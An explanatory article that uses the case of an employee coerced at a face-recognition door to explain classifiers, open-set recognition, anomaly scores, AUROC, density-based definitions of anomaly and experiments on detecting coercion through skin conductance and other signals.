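# Detecting anomalous members of a known class with machine learning, such as a face under duress

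## Classifiers, faces and the scoring of detectors

Anomaly detection is the part of machine learning concerned with inputs that depart from what is normal. A classifier, by contrast, assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "Alice", that it learned from labelled examples. A classifier can assign an input to the correct class even when something about that input should raise an alarm.

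Suppose an employee, Alice, opens a secure door at work by looking into a camera. One morning a man stands behind her with a knife at her back. The software correctly matches her face to the picture on file and, because Alice is allowed to enter, opens the door.

*Developing Coercion Detection Solutions for Biometric Security* (Matthew and Anderson, 2016) traces a coerced login of this kind through a biometric system, which recognises people by bodily traits. The attacker forces the user to present her face or finger to a sensor. Software extracts features from the reading, a matcher scores them against her stored record, and a last module grants or refuses access. The attack happens before the system measures anything, so every later step handles genuine data. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) likewise explains that coercion works because "the data is true". The system's only outputs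 are "granted" and "refused", and neither can indicate that a correctly identified user needs help.

Improving face recognition does not help detect duress, and may make it harder. The classifier has made no error that engineers could reduce, and recognition is already very good under favourable conditions. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the leading algorithms of 2023 found the correct match in 99.9 percent of searches through 12 million mugshots, given photographs of standard quality and cooperative subjects. Part of that success comes from training networks to disregard expression, lighting and the angle of the head. Whether fear shows on Alice's face is a separate and hard question, but if it does, it will affect the result of a better recogniser less.

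### From an image to a class

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A neural network passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights that this arithmetic uses. In a typical classifier the second-to-last layer produces a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. The last layer turns that list into one score per class. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, write the step as

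$$z = W\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the feature vector, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each class, and $z$ is the resulting list of scores. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the door's classifier has three classes, Alice, Bob and Carol, and produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a picture. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, which is Alice.

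The division makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes this as a closed-world assumption, meaning that every input should belong to one of the predefined classes. So 0.936 is the probability that the picture shows Alice, given that it shows Alice, Bob or Carol. The division also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 8 from every logit gives −3, −6 and −7, but the probabilities stay exactly the same because the common factor $e^{-8}$ cancels.

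This is why, in an example from Bisgin and colleagues, a classifier of handwritten digits returns one of the ten digits when given a letter. The wrong answer can also come with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may assign it to one of the two with little uncertainty, although an airplane looks like neither.

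The training objective explains this behaviour. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. With the probabilities above, the loss is about 0.07 if the picture shows Alice and about 3.07 if it shows Bob. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, and learning to tell examples apart directly lowers it only when they belong to different classes. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what separates a truck from a dog. Likewise, if calm and frightened pictures of Alice are both labelled "Alice", learning to tell them apart does not directly lower the loss.

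Some classifiers can answer "none of these". Bisgin and colleagues call this task open-set classification, as opposed to closed-set classification, where every input comes from a known class. An open-set classifier would be useful against a stranger at the door, but not when a man with a knife is threatening someone the system knows. The face in the picture would still belong to a known class, so "none of these" would be the wrong answer.

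### Four tasks on one face image

Real door systems seldom use a softmax over a fixed list of names, because the owner would have to retrain the network for each new employee. They use the same kind of feature vector differently, often alongside other software. People tend to use "face recognition" for four tasks that are better kept separate.

**Detecting a face.** A detector finds the face in the camera frame, then usually rotates it upright, crops it and shrinks it. The National Academies give 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels as common sizes, which are too coarse to show skin pores. For Alice, the crop matters more than the resolution, because a tight crop removes the man at her shoulder before the image reaches the recognition network, even if the camera captured him.

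**Verifying an identity.** The network converts the crop into a feature vector, which people in biometrics call a template. A comparator then compares this template with the one stored when Alice enrolled, for example by measuring the angle between the two vectors, and outputs a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system accepts that both pictures show the same person. Unlike the three-way softmax, this procedure can refuse a stranger, because a stranger's template should not be close enough to any stored template. The score is not a probability. The National Academies mention scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 0 to 19,000, depending on the developer. The score measures only resemblance, so it can be high even when Alice is under duress.

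**Checking that a live person is present.** An impostor might hold up a photograph of Alice or wear a mask of her. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) define liveness detection as measuring bodily traits or reactions to determine whether a sample comes from "a living subject present at the point of capture". They treat it as one part of presentation attack detection, which automatically separates honest presentations from attempts to interfere with the system. Presentation attack detection is a separate task with its own software. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on presentation attacks alone, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

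Alice also passes this check, because she is alive, present and showing her own face. In a note to their definition, ISO/IEC state that presentation attack detection "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". NIST's *Spoofs, Subversion & Suspicion*, an undated set of slides from the drafting of the standard, classes a coerced attempt as one that the capture system could find suspicious if the person presents herself in a visibly irregular way, and as undetectable as suspicious if she presents herself normally. That seems right for the sensor and software the slides cover, but it leaves open whether other measurements could do better.

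Expression-recognition software assigns a face to a category such as "fear" or "neutral", or measures how particular facial muscles have moved. Its training data is labelled by expression, so it learns from differences that identity training treats as a nuisance. Some face recognition systems also react to expression, but to check the quality of the picture. The National Academies describe software that prompts the subject to take a better photograph when the picture is blurred, a scarf hides part of the face, or the expression is not neutral. Such software might simply ask a terrified employee to try again. NIST's examples of defects for its face-analysis tests (closed eyes, blur, a mask of another person) are also faults in a picture, and the picture of Alice may have none.

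A system can therefore complete the first three tasks without error and produce no output for the fourth. Adding the fourth would not be enough to establish duress, because a frightened face can have an innocent cause and a threatened person may look calm. Duress also depends on the situation, and at least one design assesses it separately. *Technologies for enhanced user authentication using advanced sensor monitoring*, an Intel patent by Chhabra, Heldt-Sheller and colleagues (2018), describes a device that authenticates the user first. Only after that succeeds does it analyse sensor data to estimate whether the user acted under duress, and it can then send an alert or display false but plausible data.

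### Anomaly scores, thresholds and AUROC

Any detector of unusual inputs can report its result as an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more unusual inputs. This is the reverse of the similarity score, where a high number opens the door. The operator picks a threshold, and an input that scores above it raises an alarm. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise one.

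In a made-up test of twelve logins, ten are normal and have anomaly scores of 5, 10, 12, 18, 20, 25, 31, 40, 55 and 72. The other two are made under duress and have scores of 48 and 81. The scores overlap, as they nearly always do in practice, so no threshold separates the two groups.

| Threshold | Anomalies above it | Normal inputs above it | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
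| 75 | 81 | none | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 81 | 72 | 50% | 10% |
| 45 | 48, 81 | 55, 72 | 100% | 20% |
| 35 | 48, 81 | 40, 55, 72 | 100% | 30% |

A threshold of 75 catches as many anomalies as 60 with fewer false alarms, and 45 has the same advantage over 35. That leaves 75, which misses one of the two coerced employees, and 45, which catches both but also stops two of the ten people who were not coerced. Statistics alone can't settle the choice between them, because it depends on how much harm a missed case and a false alarm would each do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that a useful detector needs both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, since operators who receive too many false alarms suffer "alarm fatigue". In practice an operator has plenty of normal logins and hardly any coerced ones, so the natural procedure is to fix a tolerable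 false-alarm rate on the normal logins and accept whatever detection rate results.

To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. In the example there are 2 × 10 = 20 pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly at 81 outscores all ten normal inputs and the anomaly at 48 outscores eight, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. A detector that scored inputs at random would average 0.5, and one that ranked every anomaly above every normal input would reach 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a thousand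 would not change it.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how many anomalies they catch at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose a second detector gives the normal inputs the same scores as before but gives the two anomalies 60 and 65. Each anomaly now outscores nine normal inputs, so 18 of the 20 pairs are again ranked correctly and the AUROC is still 0.90. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the first detector catches one coerced employee and the second catches neither. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the first still catches one and the second catches both. For a detector at a door, the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore usually more useful than the AUROC. Ngan and colleagues report their results on presentation attacks as a trade-off between detection and false alarms.

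The AUROC also applies only to the kinds of anomaly in the test. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on printed photographs might have one of 0.5 on coerced employees, and the first result would not reveal this. Two anomalies are far too few for a reliable measurement. In the example, each pair moves the AUROC by 0.05, and the detection rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

The AUROC and the two rates do not depend on how common anomalies are, so they are useful for comparing detectors but can mislead someone running one. At the threshold of 45, the example produces four alarms, two of them true, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is one half. Precision is this high only because one login in six was coerced, and it falls sharply when the event is rare. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision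 against the detection rate, as a more informative measure when the inputs sought are a small share of the total.

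## What makes a member of a class anomalous

An anomaly score needs a rule for what counts as unusual, and the usual rule is low probability. Write $p(x \mid y)$ for the probability density of an input $x$ within class $y$, a measure of how thickly the members of that class crowd around $x$. The simplest definition calls $x$ an anomalous member of $y$ when

$$p(x \mid y) < \lambda$$

with the threshold $\lambda$ low enough that most of the class, say 95 percent, lies above it.

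A softmax instead estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the class given the picture. Suppose a picture of Alice in terror has a density of $10^{-9}$ among pictures of Alice and $10^{-14}$ among pictures of Bob, and Alice and Bob use the door equally often. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the picture shows Alice rather than Bob is $10^{-9}/(10^{-9}+10^{-14})$, or about 0.99999, even though the picture is extremely unusual for Alice.

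So $p(x \mid y)$ is the right kind of quantity, but a threshold on it is not an adequate definition of an anomaly. Whether an image counts as anomalous also depends on the features used to describe it, the examples used to represent the class, and the purpose of detection.

### The same data in other coordinates

Density is probability per unit of something, so it changes when the units do. Suppose the door also records how long Alice takes to look into the camera after she reaches it. In this example, 90 percent of her logins take between 1 and 10 seconds and the other 10 percent take between 10 and 20 seconds, spread evenly within each range. The density is 0.1 per second for a 2-second login and 0.01 per second for a 15-second one, so the slow login looks ten times as unusual.

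A second engineer stores the same logins as rates, $1/t$ instead of $t$. The density of a rate is the old density times $t^2$, which gives 0.4 for the 2-second login and 2.25 for the 15-second one. The quick login is now the unusual one, with less than a fifth of the other's density. The logins are the same, and either engineer could calculate the other's numbers from their own.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this effect. If a reversible function $f$ re-describes the data, the density becomes

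$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. Le Lan and Dinh hold that whether something is an anomaly is a fact about the thing itself, so a detector with unlimited data should reach the same verdict under any reversible description. A density threshold does not, even when the density is exactly right.

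They prove that for nearly any ranking of the inputs, there is a reversible description whose densities reproduce it, and that stretching a single coordinate is enough to produce that description. In two or more dimensions, a re-description can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. This matters for networks trained to give their feature vectors a standard bell-shaped distribution, because the overall shape does not determine where any particular input should sit in it.

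Their example with ordinary pixel values doesn't depend on unusual coordinates. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white specks as anomalous, but a density threshold flags only the dark grey, because the blacks are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the whites and so have the same density.

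Density detectors can work, but only when their features suit the anomalies sought, which the density itself does not guarantee. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumption explicit, for instance by scoring each input with a ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is a background distribution that describes where anomalies come from. If login times under duress were spread evenly from 1 to 20 seconds, the ratio would be 1.9 for the 2-second login and 0.19 for the 15-second one. Using rates instead of times would give the same ratios, because the factor $t^2$ cancels. The drawback is that someone has to guess $q$.

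The proofs cover only continuous data. Probabilities of whole ranges also stay the same when the data is re-described (10 percent of Alice's logins take longer than 10 seconds in either engineer's records), but someone has to choose the ranges.

### Whose normal, and in what circumstances

The next choice is the reference set, the examples a member is compared with. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) gives the example of credit card fraud, where the reference set is one cardholder's history and a payment stands out because it is very high compared with what that person normally spends. The same payment can be ordinary for the bank's customers as a group.

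Whether a face is anomalous depends on which faces it is compared with. Suppose the gap between an employee's eyelids averages 10 mm across the whole company, with a standard deviation of 1.2 mm, while Alice's averages 9 mm with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. One morning hers measures 10.2 mm. That is only 0.17 standard deviations above the company average, but 4 standard deviations above her own, so her eyes are unusually wide for her. Bob's gap is always about 13 mm, so he would look anomalous every day compared with the whole company, even though that width is normal for him.

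A personal reference set is therefore more sensitive and, for people like Bob, fairer. But it needs enough pictures of Alice to establish her range, which won't exist if she is a new employee, and it treats anything she does for the first time as anomalous.

A data point can also be anomalous in one context and normal in another, which Chandola and colleagues call a contextual anomaly. For someone who usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, spending $1,000 in a week in July is a contextual anomaly. The definition divides measurements into contextual attributes, such as the date or place, which define the situation, and behavioural attributes, such as the amount spent, which the detector evaluates in that situation.

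Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, turn this split into a method. The user names "environmental" attributes, which would never be signs of an anomaly in themselves but affect what to expect of the others. The detector then scores the other attributes by their probability given the environmental ones. Scoring all the attributes jointly can give a different result. Suppose 1 percent of Alice's logins are at night, and she looks exhausted in half of those but in only 1 percent of her daytime logins. Exhausted night logins make up 0.5 percent of all logins and exhausted daytime logins 0.99 percent, so a detector that scores time and face jointly rates the night ones as more anomalous. Given the hour, however, exhaustion has a probability of 0.5 at night and 0.01 by day, so the conditional detector rates the daytime ones as more anomalous.

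The designer has to decide which attributes count as environment, and a wrong choice can badly impair detection. If the designer treats the presence of a second person as environment, the man standing close behind Alice can only change what counts as normal for her face. If the records contain a few tense faces with strangers nearby, a frightened expression counts as more normal with the man there than without him, and Alice's anomaly score goes down. A duress detector should therefore treat the man's presence as an attribute that can itself be suspicious.

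Chandola and colleagues also describe collective anomalies, which are groups of data points that are anomalous together, though each point may be normal alone. Their example is a heart trace that stays at an ordinary low value for an abnormally long time. Another might be Alice opening five storerooms in four minutes, even though each of the five pictures looks normal.

### The definition

Rarity alone doesn't make a member of a class anomalous. Chandola and colleagues treat relevance to the analyst as a key feature of an anomaly, and they classify irregularities that interest nobody as noise. Hendrycks and colleagues list sorting anomalies into negligible nuisances and potential hazards as future work.

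With these choices written in, an input $x$ is an anomalous member of class $y$ if it really belongs to $y$, if it is unusual among the members of a stated reference set, and if the way in which it is unusual matters for a stated purpose. A detector's score can measure only the unusualness. One natural form is

$$s(x) = -\log p_R(\varphi(x) \mid y, c)$$

where $R$ is the reference set, $\varphi(x)$ the features that describe the input and $c$ the circumstances. The purpose appears nowhere in the formula. It enters through the choice of $R$, $\varphi$ and $c$, and again when somebody decides what to do about a high score.

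### Neighbouring tasks

Researchers have several names for the search for unusual inputs and have often used them loosely. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the labels stay the same, as when drawings replace photographs of the same objects. In a semantic shift, the labels change, usually because a new class appears. The table applies this scheme to Alice, with her identity as the class.

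| Task | What it looks for | Result for Alice under duress |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | A change in appearance within the same category | Alarm, if she looks different |
| Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection | Members of a new class | No alarm |
| Open-set recognition | Members of a new class, while also naming members of the known ones | "Alice", no alarm |
| OOD detection, as most researchers practise it | The same as open-set recognition, over a wider range of tasks and methods | "Alice", no alarm |
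| Outlier detection | Anything markedly different from the bulk of a collection available all at once | Alarm on a later review, if she looks different |

Another difference, Yang and colleagues observe, is that novelty detection treats a new kind of input as something to learn from, whereas anomaly detection tends to treat it as an error or an attack. The natural response to a novelty is to add it to the model of what is normal.

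Open-set recognition deserves a closer look because face verification is an instance of it. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, point out that a system checking one claimed identity must treat all other people as possible impostors, and it can't have pictures of them all. They call the region far from any known example "open space", where a system has no good basis for assigning a label. Scheirer and colleagues measure the risk of accepting inputs from this region as

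$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the system accepts $x$ as Alice and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the open space that it accepts, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and all the training pictures of Alice. If the system accepts a region of volume 10, and 8 of those 10 units lie far from any known picture of her, the risk is 0.8. Shrinking the region lowers this risk but starts to exclude real pictures of Alice, so training minimises a weighted sum of the open-space risk and the error on the training data.

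Terry Boult, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the subject at a National Academies workshop in 2018. According to the proceedings, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019), he described open-set recognition as a mixture of two very different problems, recognising many classes and detecting anomalies or novelties. He said the question for any such system is "how far is too far?" In face recognition, the unknowns include both objects that aren't faces and people the system has never enrolled.

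Coercion need not take Alice far at all. Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a problem is by

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2T}{E+G}}$$

where $T$ is the number of classes in training, $E$ the number in testing and $G$ the number the system has to identify. With the same 50 employees in all three roles, the openness is $1-\sqrt{100/100}$, or zero. If half of them log in at knifepoint it is still zero, because coercion adds no class.

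The scheme has changed since 2021, mainly because of vision-language models, which match pictures to written descriptions. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that open-set recognition has merged into out-of-distribution detection. Semantic anomaly detection with a single normal class now attracts little new research, partly because scores on its common benchmarks reached about 99 percent. They add that finer-grained data could renew interest in it.

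Those scores are little evidence of how well a detector would work in Alice's case, because typical benchmarks of this kind test whether it can tell one sort of object from quite different sorts. Ahmed and Courville (2019) object in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that practical uses of one-class detection usually concern subtle variations of the same object.

Miyai and colleagues also record a new definition, under which an input to these models is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. The user's purpose thus becomes part of the task, as far as a class name can express it. A guard who typed "calm employee" instead of "employee" would change which pictures count as OOD, even if the model could not reliably tell calm employees from others.

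### Why a coerced face does not fit

Terror on Alice's face is a covariate shift for an identity classifier, because the image looks different but the correct label is still "Alice". *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, states the usual convention that covariate-shifted inputs count as in-distribution, since the classifier should be able to classify them. Under this convention, a detector that flags Alice's terror has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues note that detecting covariate shift is controversial because related research tries to make models work despite it.

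The guard uses different labels because he wants to know whether to send help, and the same change in the picture may change that answer. Ahmed and Courville explain that both views can be right because the context decides which factors carry meaning. They argue that a detector should flag changes in those factors and tolerate changes in the rest. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should name the bed correctly and ignore the odd surroundings. By this reasoning, the door's identity check should tolerate changes in expression and its duress check should take them into account, so the same image can be normal for one and anomalous for the other.

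Yang and colleagues leave some room for this with a broader definition, under which OOD detection finds inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They mention medical images as a case where a model might reject anything that departs from its training data. A door controlled by such a model would stop Alice when she was afraid, but it would also stop her after a haircut.

The case is worse when Alice keeps her composure and the camera records the same sort of picture as every other morning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a concept shift as a change in the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ while the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ stays the same. The term nearly fits here, since the same calm face means "let her in" on most days and "send help" today. No function of the face picture alone can separate the two, however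 good its features, so a detector would need some other measurement, such as a wider view that includes the man. This makes the anomaly contextual, a kind that Yang and colleagues expressly leave out of their survey.

"Shift" is in any case a slightly awkward word for a single event. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly can lie in a sparse part of the training distribution without any shift. If Alice's reference set already contains one picture of her looking terrified, a second would not strictly be out of distribution, but it could still be an anomaly, and the guard would still want to know about it.

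### Seven inputs at the door

The definition gives different answers for seven inputs that a door camera might receive.

| Input | What it belongs to | Reference set that makes it unusual | Alarm wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice under duress, visibly afraid | Alice | Her own past logins, and probably everyone's logins at this door | Yes |
| Alice laughing for the first time on record | Alice | Her own past logins | No |
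| Alice in new glasses | Alice | Her own past logins | No |
| Alice's twin sister, claiming to be Alice | Faces, but not Alice | Alice's past logins, if the features can separate twins | Yes |
| Alice's photograph, held up to the camera | Pictures of Alice, but not live people | Live faces at this door | Yes |
| A morph, blended from Alice's face and another person's | Faces, and only partly Alice | Unedited photographs | Yes, especially at enrolment |
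| A potted plant | Not a face | All faces | No, just ignore it |

The plant would probably score highest of the seven on most general descriptions of an image, but it is the least interesting of them. The twin, whose face is normal, may get one of the lowest scores. If the door opens for her, the recogniser has made an ordinary identification error, so she is not an anomalous member of the class "Alice".

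Whether the photograph is anomalous depends on what the class is. If "Alice" means pictures of Alice, the photograph is a member, and compared with a reference set of portraits it might be unusually typical. Compared with live faces at this door, it may have the wrong glare, or edges where no face has edges. Yang and colleagues place the recognition of forged biometrics under sensory anomaly detection for this sort of reason, since the subject is the same but the surface differs.

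A morph blends two people's faces, so its membership in either person's class is a matter of degree. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, which a classifier trained only on lions and tigers should score 50–50. A face verifier compares the picture with one stored template at a time, so it cannot divide its score between two people in this way and may accept the morph as a match for both.

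Alice's new glasses are a novelty in the sense used by Chandola and colleagues, and it is sensible to add the picture to her reference set so that later logins with the glasses count as normal.

The laugh is harder because a detector that has only Alice's past logins could easily give her first laugh and her first look of terror the same score. The pooled set helps, since other employees presumably laugh at the door quite often and seldom look terrified. It helps less if Alice arrives in tears after a phone call, which is rare for everyone but doesn't require a guard. A density ratio with coerced logins as the background distribution could in principle distinguish tears from duress, but someone would first have to find out what people look like when they log in under threat.

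## Whether coercion shows in a face or body

A detector that reads duress from Alice's face or body needs four things to be true:

1. Coercion makes people frightened or stressed.
2. Fear and stress produce signs that an instrument can measure.
3. Those signs differ from the person's ordinary variation.
4. The sensor can capture them in the few seconds a login takes.

The detector misses coerced people who stay calm, feel afraid without showing it, or show it too briefly for the sensor. It raises a false alarm if an employee shows the same signs after running for a bus. The misses compound. Suppose 90 percent of coerced employees are frightened, 60 percent of those show a measurable sign, and the sensor captures that sign in 80 percent of cases. The sensor then captures a sign in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43 percent, of coerced logins, and the detection threshold may exclude some of those.

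Laboratory experiments provide fair evidence that pressure from another person makes people sweat measurably. The evidence that fear shows on the face is weaker, and there is hardly any on whether duress looks different from everyday stress.

### Three kinds of technique

Matthew and Anderson divide coercion detection into involuntary, voluntary and environmental techniques. Involuntary techniques measure reactions the user doesn't control, such as sweating, blood pressure or facial muscle movements. In voluntary techniques, the user deliberately sends a signal, for example by pressing a panic key or offering a finger she has registered for emergencies. Environmental techniques measure the surroundings, such as how many people are near the sensor.

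Only the involuntary techniques depend on all four premises. A voluntary signal works even if Alice is calm, as long as she remembers it and can give it unnoticed. A proximity sensor doesn't depend on Alice's state. Matthew and Anderson dismiss most environmental techniques because of false alarms, such as when two employees carry a heavy parcel together. That seems a little hasty for a door like Alice's, because if she keeps her composure and sends no signal, only the surroundings are left to measure. They do suggest using an environmental technique as a second check alongside one that measures emotion.

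A proposed technique for faces, called facial micro-movement, builds on the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that breaks expressions down into small muscle movements called action units. Raising the upper eyelids is one action unit and stretching the lips sideways is another. Software would look for the action units associated with fear, anger or distress while the user logs in, compare them with stored templates and respond to a match. A face recognition system already has the camera, so it would need only extra software. One difficulty mentioned in the proposal is that FACS results can vary with the person who does the coding.

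Matthew and Anderson did not test the proposal. To indicate what involuntary techniques can achieve, they cite research on poker players that detected stress with 82 percent success and lying with 71 percent. They consider those figures poor for a security system.

In the doctoral thesis *Novel approaches to biometric security*, Matthew (2016) develops a way to compare such techniques by criteria including how many people can use them, how easily a sensor can collect the data and how easily an attacker can get round them. The thesis also develops an algorithm that works with simulated users. Matthew and Canning present a similar algorithm in *An Algorithmic Approach for Optimising Biometric Systems Using Liveness and Coercion Detection*. It gives a combination of checks a security value so that an organisation can compare set-ups without building them. This value may help someone choose between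 a panic key and a camera, but it can't show whether frightened people move the muscles that the camera is meant to detect.

### Putting people under pressure

*Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (Gupta and Gao, 2010) reports an experiment on people under stress. Skin conductance measures how easily the skin carries a weak electric current, and it rises under stress. Gupta and Gao wanted to build a system that generates a cryptographic key from a user's voice and skin conductance, but fails when the user is under threat. Attackers who know that a frightened user can't produce the key have less reason to threaten the user.

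The system records about ten seconds of skin conductance and turns it into a list of features:

$$\varphi_i = \alpha_i \cdot \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} f_j$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_\ell$ are the successive readings and $\alpha_i$ is a fixed random number that differs for each feature. Each feature gives one bit, 1 if the feature reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The bit selects one of two cells in a table. For a feature that is stable when the user is calm, one cell holds a real piece of the key and the other holds junk.

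If $\alpha_i$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 2, the bit changes when the average conductance reaches 8 microsiemens. If Alice averages 7 when calm and 9 when afraid, the bit changes when she is afraid, which selects the junk. The system tolerates a few wrong bits, so the key fails only if fear changes several.

Every feature in this formula is a multiple of the same average, so the system in effect measures one quantity, Alice's average conductance over ten seconds. Anything else that raises this average will look the same as fear. Gupta and Gao note that some skin lotions raise it.

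The researchers recruited 43 students aged 18 to 30 and tried two ways of causing stress. In one experiment, the students watched pleasant pictures and then a horror film, while a fake display of their heartbeat gradually sped up. In the other, each student typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy all the data. The researchers had programmed the computer to restart after three minutes whatever the student did. They left the student alone with the error messages for a while, then came in and accused the student of pressing the key. Some students kept apologising, and some confessed to pressing it.

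Gupta and Gao use the term "false positive" for a key that the system wrongly releases, which here means a missed case of stress. In the ALT-key experiment, at one setting, the system detected 96.8 percent of the stressed samples and had a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent, the share of calm samples it wrongly refused. Error rates were higher with the horror film, which Gupta and Gao attribute to some clips not being frightening enough. When they combined skin conductance with a spoken password, the system wrongly released keys to impostors and stressed users 6 to 15 percent of the time at the lower thresholds and up to 22 percent of the time at the upper ones.

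These are good results for a single sitting, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The calm part of each experiment always came before the stressful part, so a rise in conductance for any other reason would have counted as successful detection. Four of the 43 students became nervous and detached the sensors, and the analysis excludes them, so some of the strongest reactions may be missing. No student repeated the test on another day. The students also kept their hands still in a quiet, air-conditioned office, while Alice might arrive at her door wet from the rain.

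*Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012) used actors to stage a threat, which is closer to coercion than a false accusation is. A friendly researcher gave each student the password to her laptop. The student then watched pleasant scenery while sensors recorded a calm baseline. A second researcher came in, behaved rudely, and copied saved passwords from the laptop while the first was out of the room. Later he returned, sent her away, tried to guess the password, and then pressed the student to reveal it, threatening to complain to his professor.

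Of the 29 students who completed the study, 86 percent said that they had felt nervous and stressed, and the rest were neutral. Four gave up the password. At one setting the system missed 3.1 percent of the samples from the confrontation and raised false alarms on 1.7 percent of the calm ones. (This paper swaps the usual labels as well, and calls a missed coercion a "false alarm".)

The two results don't fully agree. If 14 percent of the students felt neutral but the system missed only about 3 percent of the samples, it must have flagged most of the neutral students' samples too, assuming each student contributed about equally. Perhaps those students were more nervous than they admitted. The system may also have been responding to something other than nerves, since the students sat quietly in front of a video for the baseline but talked to an angry stranger during the test. An ordinary argument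 might have produced the same readings. Gupta and colleagues add that the acting varied between sessions.

Even so, the two studies make it plausible that most people sweat more when another person pressures them, and that a sensor on the fingers can detect this. Being threatened with a knife would presumably have a stronger effect than dealing with a rude student. The effect might also be different, because some people freeze or go numb in extreme danger, and neither experiment could test that.

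### Duress and an ordinary bad morning

The false-alarm rates of about 2 percent come from people who were watching scenery or typing undisturbed, but employees arrive at work in many other states. Matthew and Anderson give the example of someone whose blood pressure is high because he jogged to work. They also doubt that stress is a suitable sign of coercion, since it is so common in workplaces. Gupta and Gao did not test people who were happy, sad or angry, and they expect more false alarms in those states.

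An uncommon condition that the experiments left out can cause most of a detector's false alarms. Suppose Alice runs for the bus on one morning in ten, and the detector raises a false alarm on 60 percent of those mornings but on only 2 percent of her calm ones. Her overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60, or 7.8 percent, and more than three quarters of the false alarms come from the mornings when she runs.

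A system could avoid this problem by checking for the absence of a specific calm response instead of the presence of stress. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) tried this with music in *Chill-Pass*. Some pieces give a listener shivers of pleasure, which change the heart rate and brain waves. A user registers her response to a one-minute passage and logs in by listening to it again. The researchers argue that stress would distort the response, so a coerced user would fail to log in.

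The test compared five students' registered responses with later recordings in 100 simulated logins. The system accepted all five genuine attempts and wrongly accepted 7 of 80 attempts by other people, so it was correct in 78 of these 85 cases, or 91.8 percent. A system that rejected everyone would have been correct in 80 of them, or 94 percent.

In the other 15 logins, the right person listened to the wrong music, and the system accepted ten of them. Wolotsky and colleagues explain that a person's baseline readings are similar whatever is playing, and that different pieces may affect the same person in similar ways. But if the readings stay close enough to pass when the music changes, they may not change enough to fail when the listener is afraid. The experiment didn't test this because Wolotsky and colleagues thought it unethical to threaten people. They relied on earlier research about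 stress instead.

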